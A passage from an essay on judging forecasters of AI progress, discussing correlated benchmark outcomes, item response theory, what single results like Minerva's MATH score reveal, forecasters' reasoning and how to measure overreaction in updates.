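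Nearly all of these estimates assume that the questions are independent. Aldous points out that his model also treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. He tried a version in which half the contestants always guessed too high and the other half too low. Some of them then did well whenever unusually many or few of the events happened.

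When outcomes are correlated, a poor forecaster who leans the same way on every question is much more likely to beat a better one by luck. Suppose 100 events each have a true probability of 50%, and a forecaster says 60% every time. To beat someone who correctly says 50%, the forecaster needs at least 56 of the events to happen. The chance of that is about 14% if the events are independent, but about a third if each pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.05. A forecaster who picks 40% or 60% at random for each event doesn't benefit from the correlation, and wins about 15% of the time either way.

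AI forecasting contests fall far short of the question counts in these studies. The first Hypermind contest had sixteen benchmark questions over four years, and the 2025 survey had five benchmarks. If the results within a yearly round have an average correlation of 0.5, the round provides less evidence than two independent questions, however many questions the organisers ask. At that rate, collecting as much evidence as 100 independent questions provide would take more than 50 years.

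Weighting questions statistically may not help. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe item response theory, a method from school testing that gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. If one release settles five questions, the same people will do well on all five. Under a simple version of the method, those questions could then appear unusually good at revealing skill and get extra weight, when they should get less.

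Another approach scores people before the results are known, by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's average. This works fairly well when the crowd is roughly right. In 2021, though, it would have given a very poor score to anyone who correctly forecast 50% accuracy on the MATH benchmark for June 2022.

### What a single event can still show

A single outcome can be strong evidence that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow if the forecast gave it almost no chance. Suppose someone forecast the 2022 MATH record with a bell curve centred on 12.7% and a standard deviation of 10 points. That curve gives about a 1 in 12,000 chance of a score of 50.3% or more, which Minerva achieved. Suppose an observer was 99% sure beforehand that the forecaster's ranges were sound, but thought a result like this had a 5% chance if they were too narrow. After Minerva, the observer should be about 86% sure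 that the ranges were too narrow. The inference would be weaker if the forecasting website had limited the width of the curve.

One result that falls within a forecaster's very wide range is weak evidence of skill, because such a range will contain almost any result. The width of a range is most useful when an observer can compare it with how far similar records have moved in the past.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer security researcher Carlini (2024) made a public forecasting quiz because many people held very confident opinions about where AI was going but had never checked how their confidence had fared. Carlini thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier. Writing down a range at least lets them check that confidence against what happens.

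Forecasters' stated reasons can be informative before there is any result. RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey, has an estimated maximum score for each of its seven tasks, and these maximums average 1.82. The survey gave respondents these figures, but some still forecast a score above 1.82. Epoch AI read their explanations and suspects that they had not considered the limit. Overlooking it is a fault in reasoning whatever score the best model went on to achieve.

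Knowing forecasters' reasons also helps identify which belief an outcome tests. Some people expect AI to take decades to replace human workers because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly. Others also expect it to take decades, but they think scores will rise quickly and reveal little about useful work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects advanced AI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A record on FrontierMath would count against someone who expected slow progress on benchmarks, but it would be little evidence against the view that benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work. An observer who didn't know the forecasters' reasons might mark both kinds of sceptic wrong.

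The way people revise their forecasts is a third source of evidence, and one release can prompt everybody to revise. Atanasov and Himmelstein list three things to measure: how often people update, how far they move, and how often they simply re-enter their previous answer. Lifland explained one of his own revisions in *Personal forecasting retrospective*. He wrote that his median date for advanced AI had moved earlier, to 2050, partly because the MATH result had made him adjust his intuitions, and he also credited his own second thoughts and another forecaster's work.

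Fast updating isn't always good. People who answered the 2025 survey after the o3 announcement moved their FrontierMath forecasts in the right direction but slightly too far. On yes-or-no questions, one can check for overreaction by adding up the squares of a forecaster's revisions. If the forecaster starts at probability *p* and responds correctly to all later news, the total should be *p*(1 − *p*) on average. A total well above that suggests overreaction, and one well below it suggests that the forecaster was slow to learn or rarely checked the news.

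Manifold's market on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky opened at 58%, fell to 40%, rose to about 85%, dropped to 45% and then jumped to 93% before it resolved "yes". The squares of those changes add up to 0.63. If traders responded correctly to news, the sum would average 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. Traders may therefore have overreacted, though picking out the peaks and troughs exaggerates the total, and one market can swing that much by chance.
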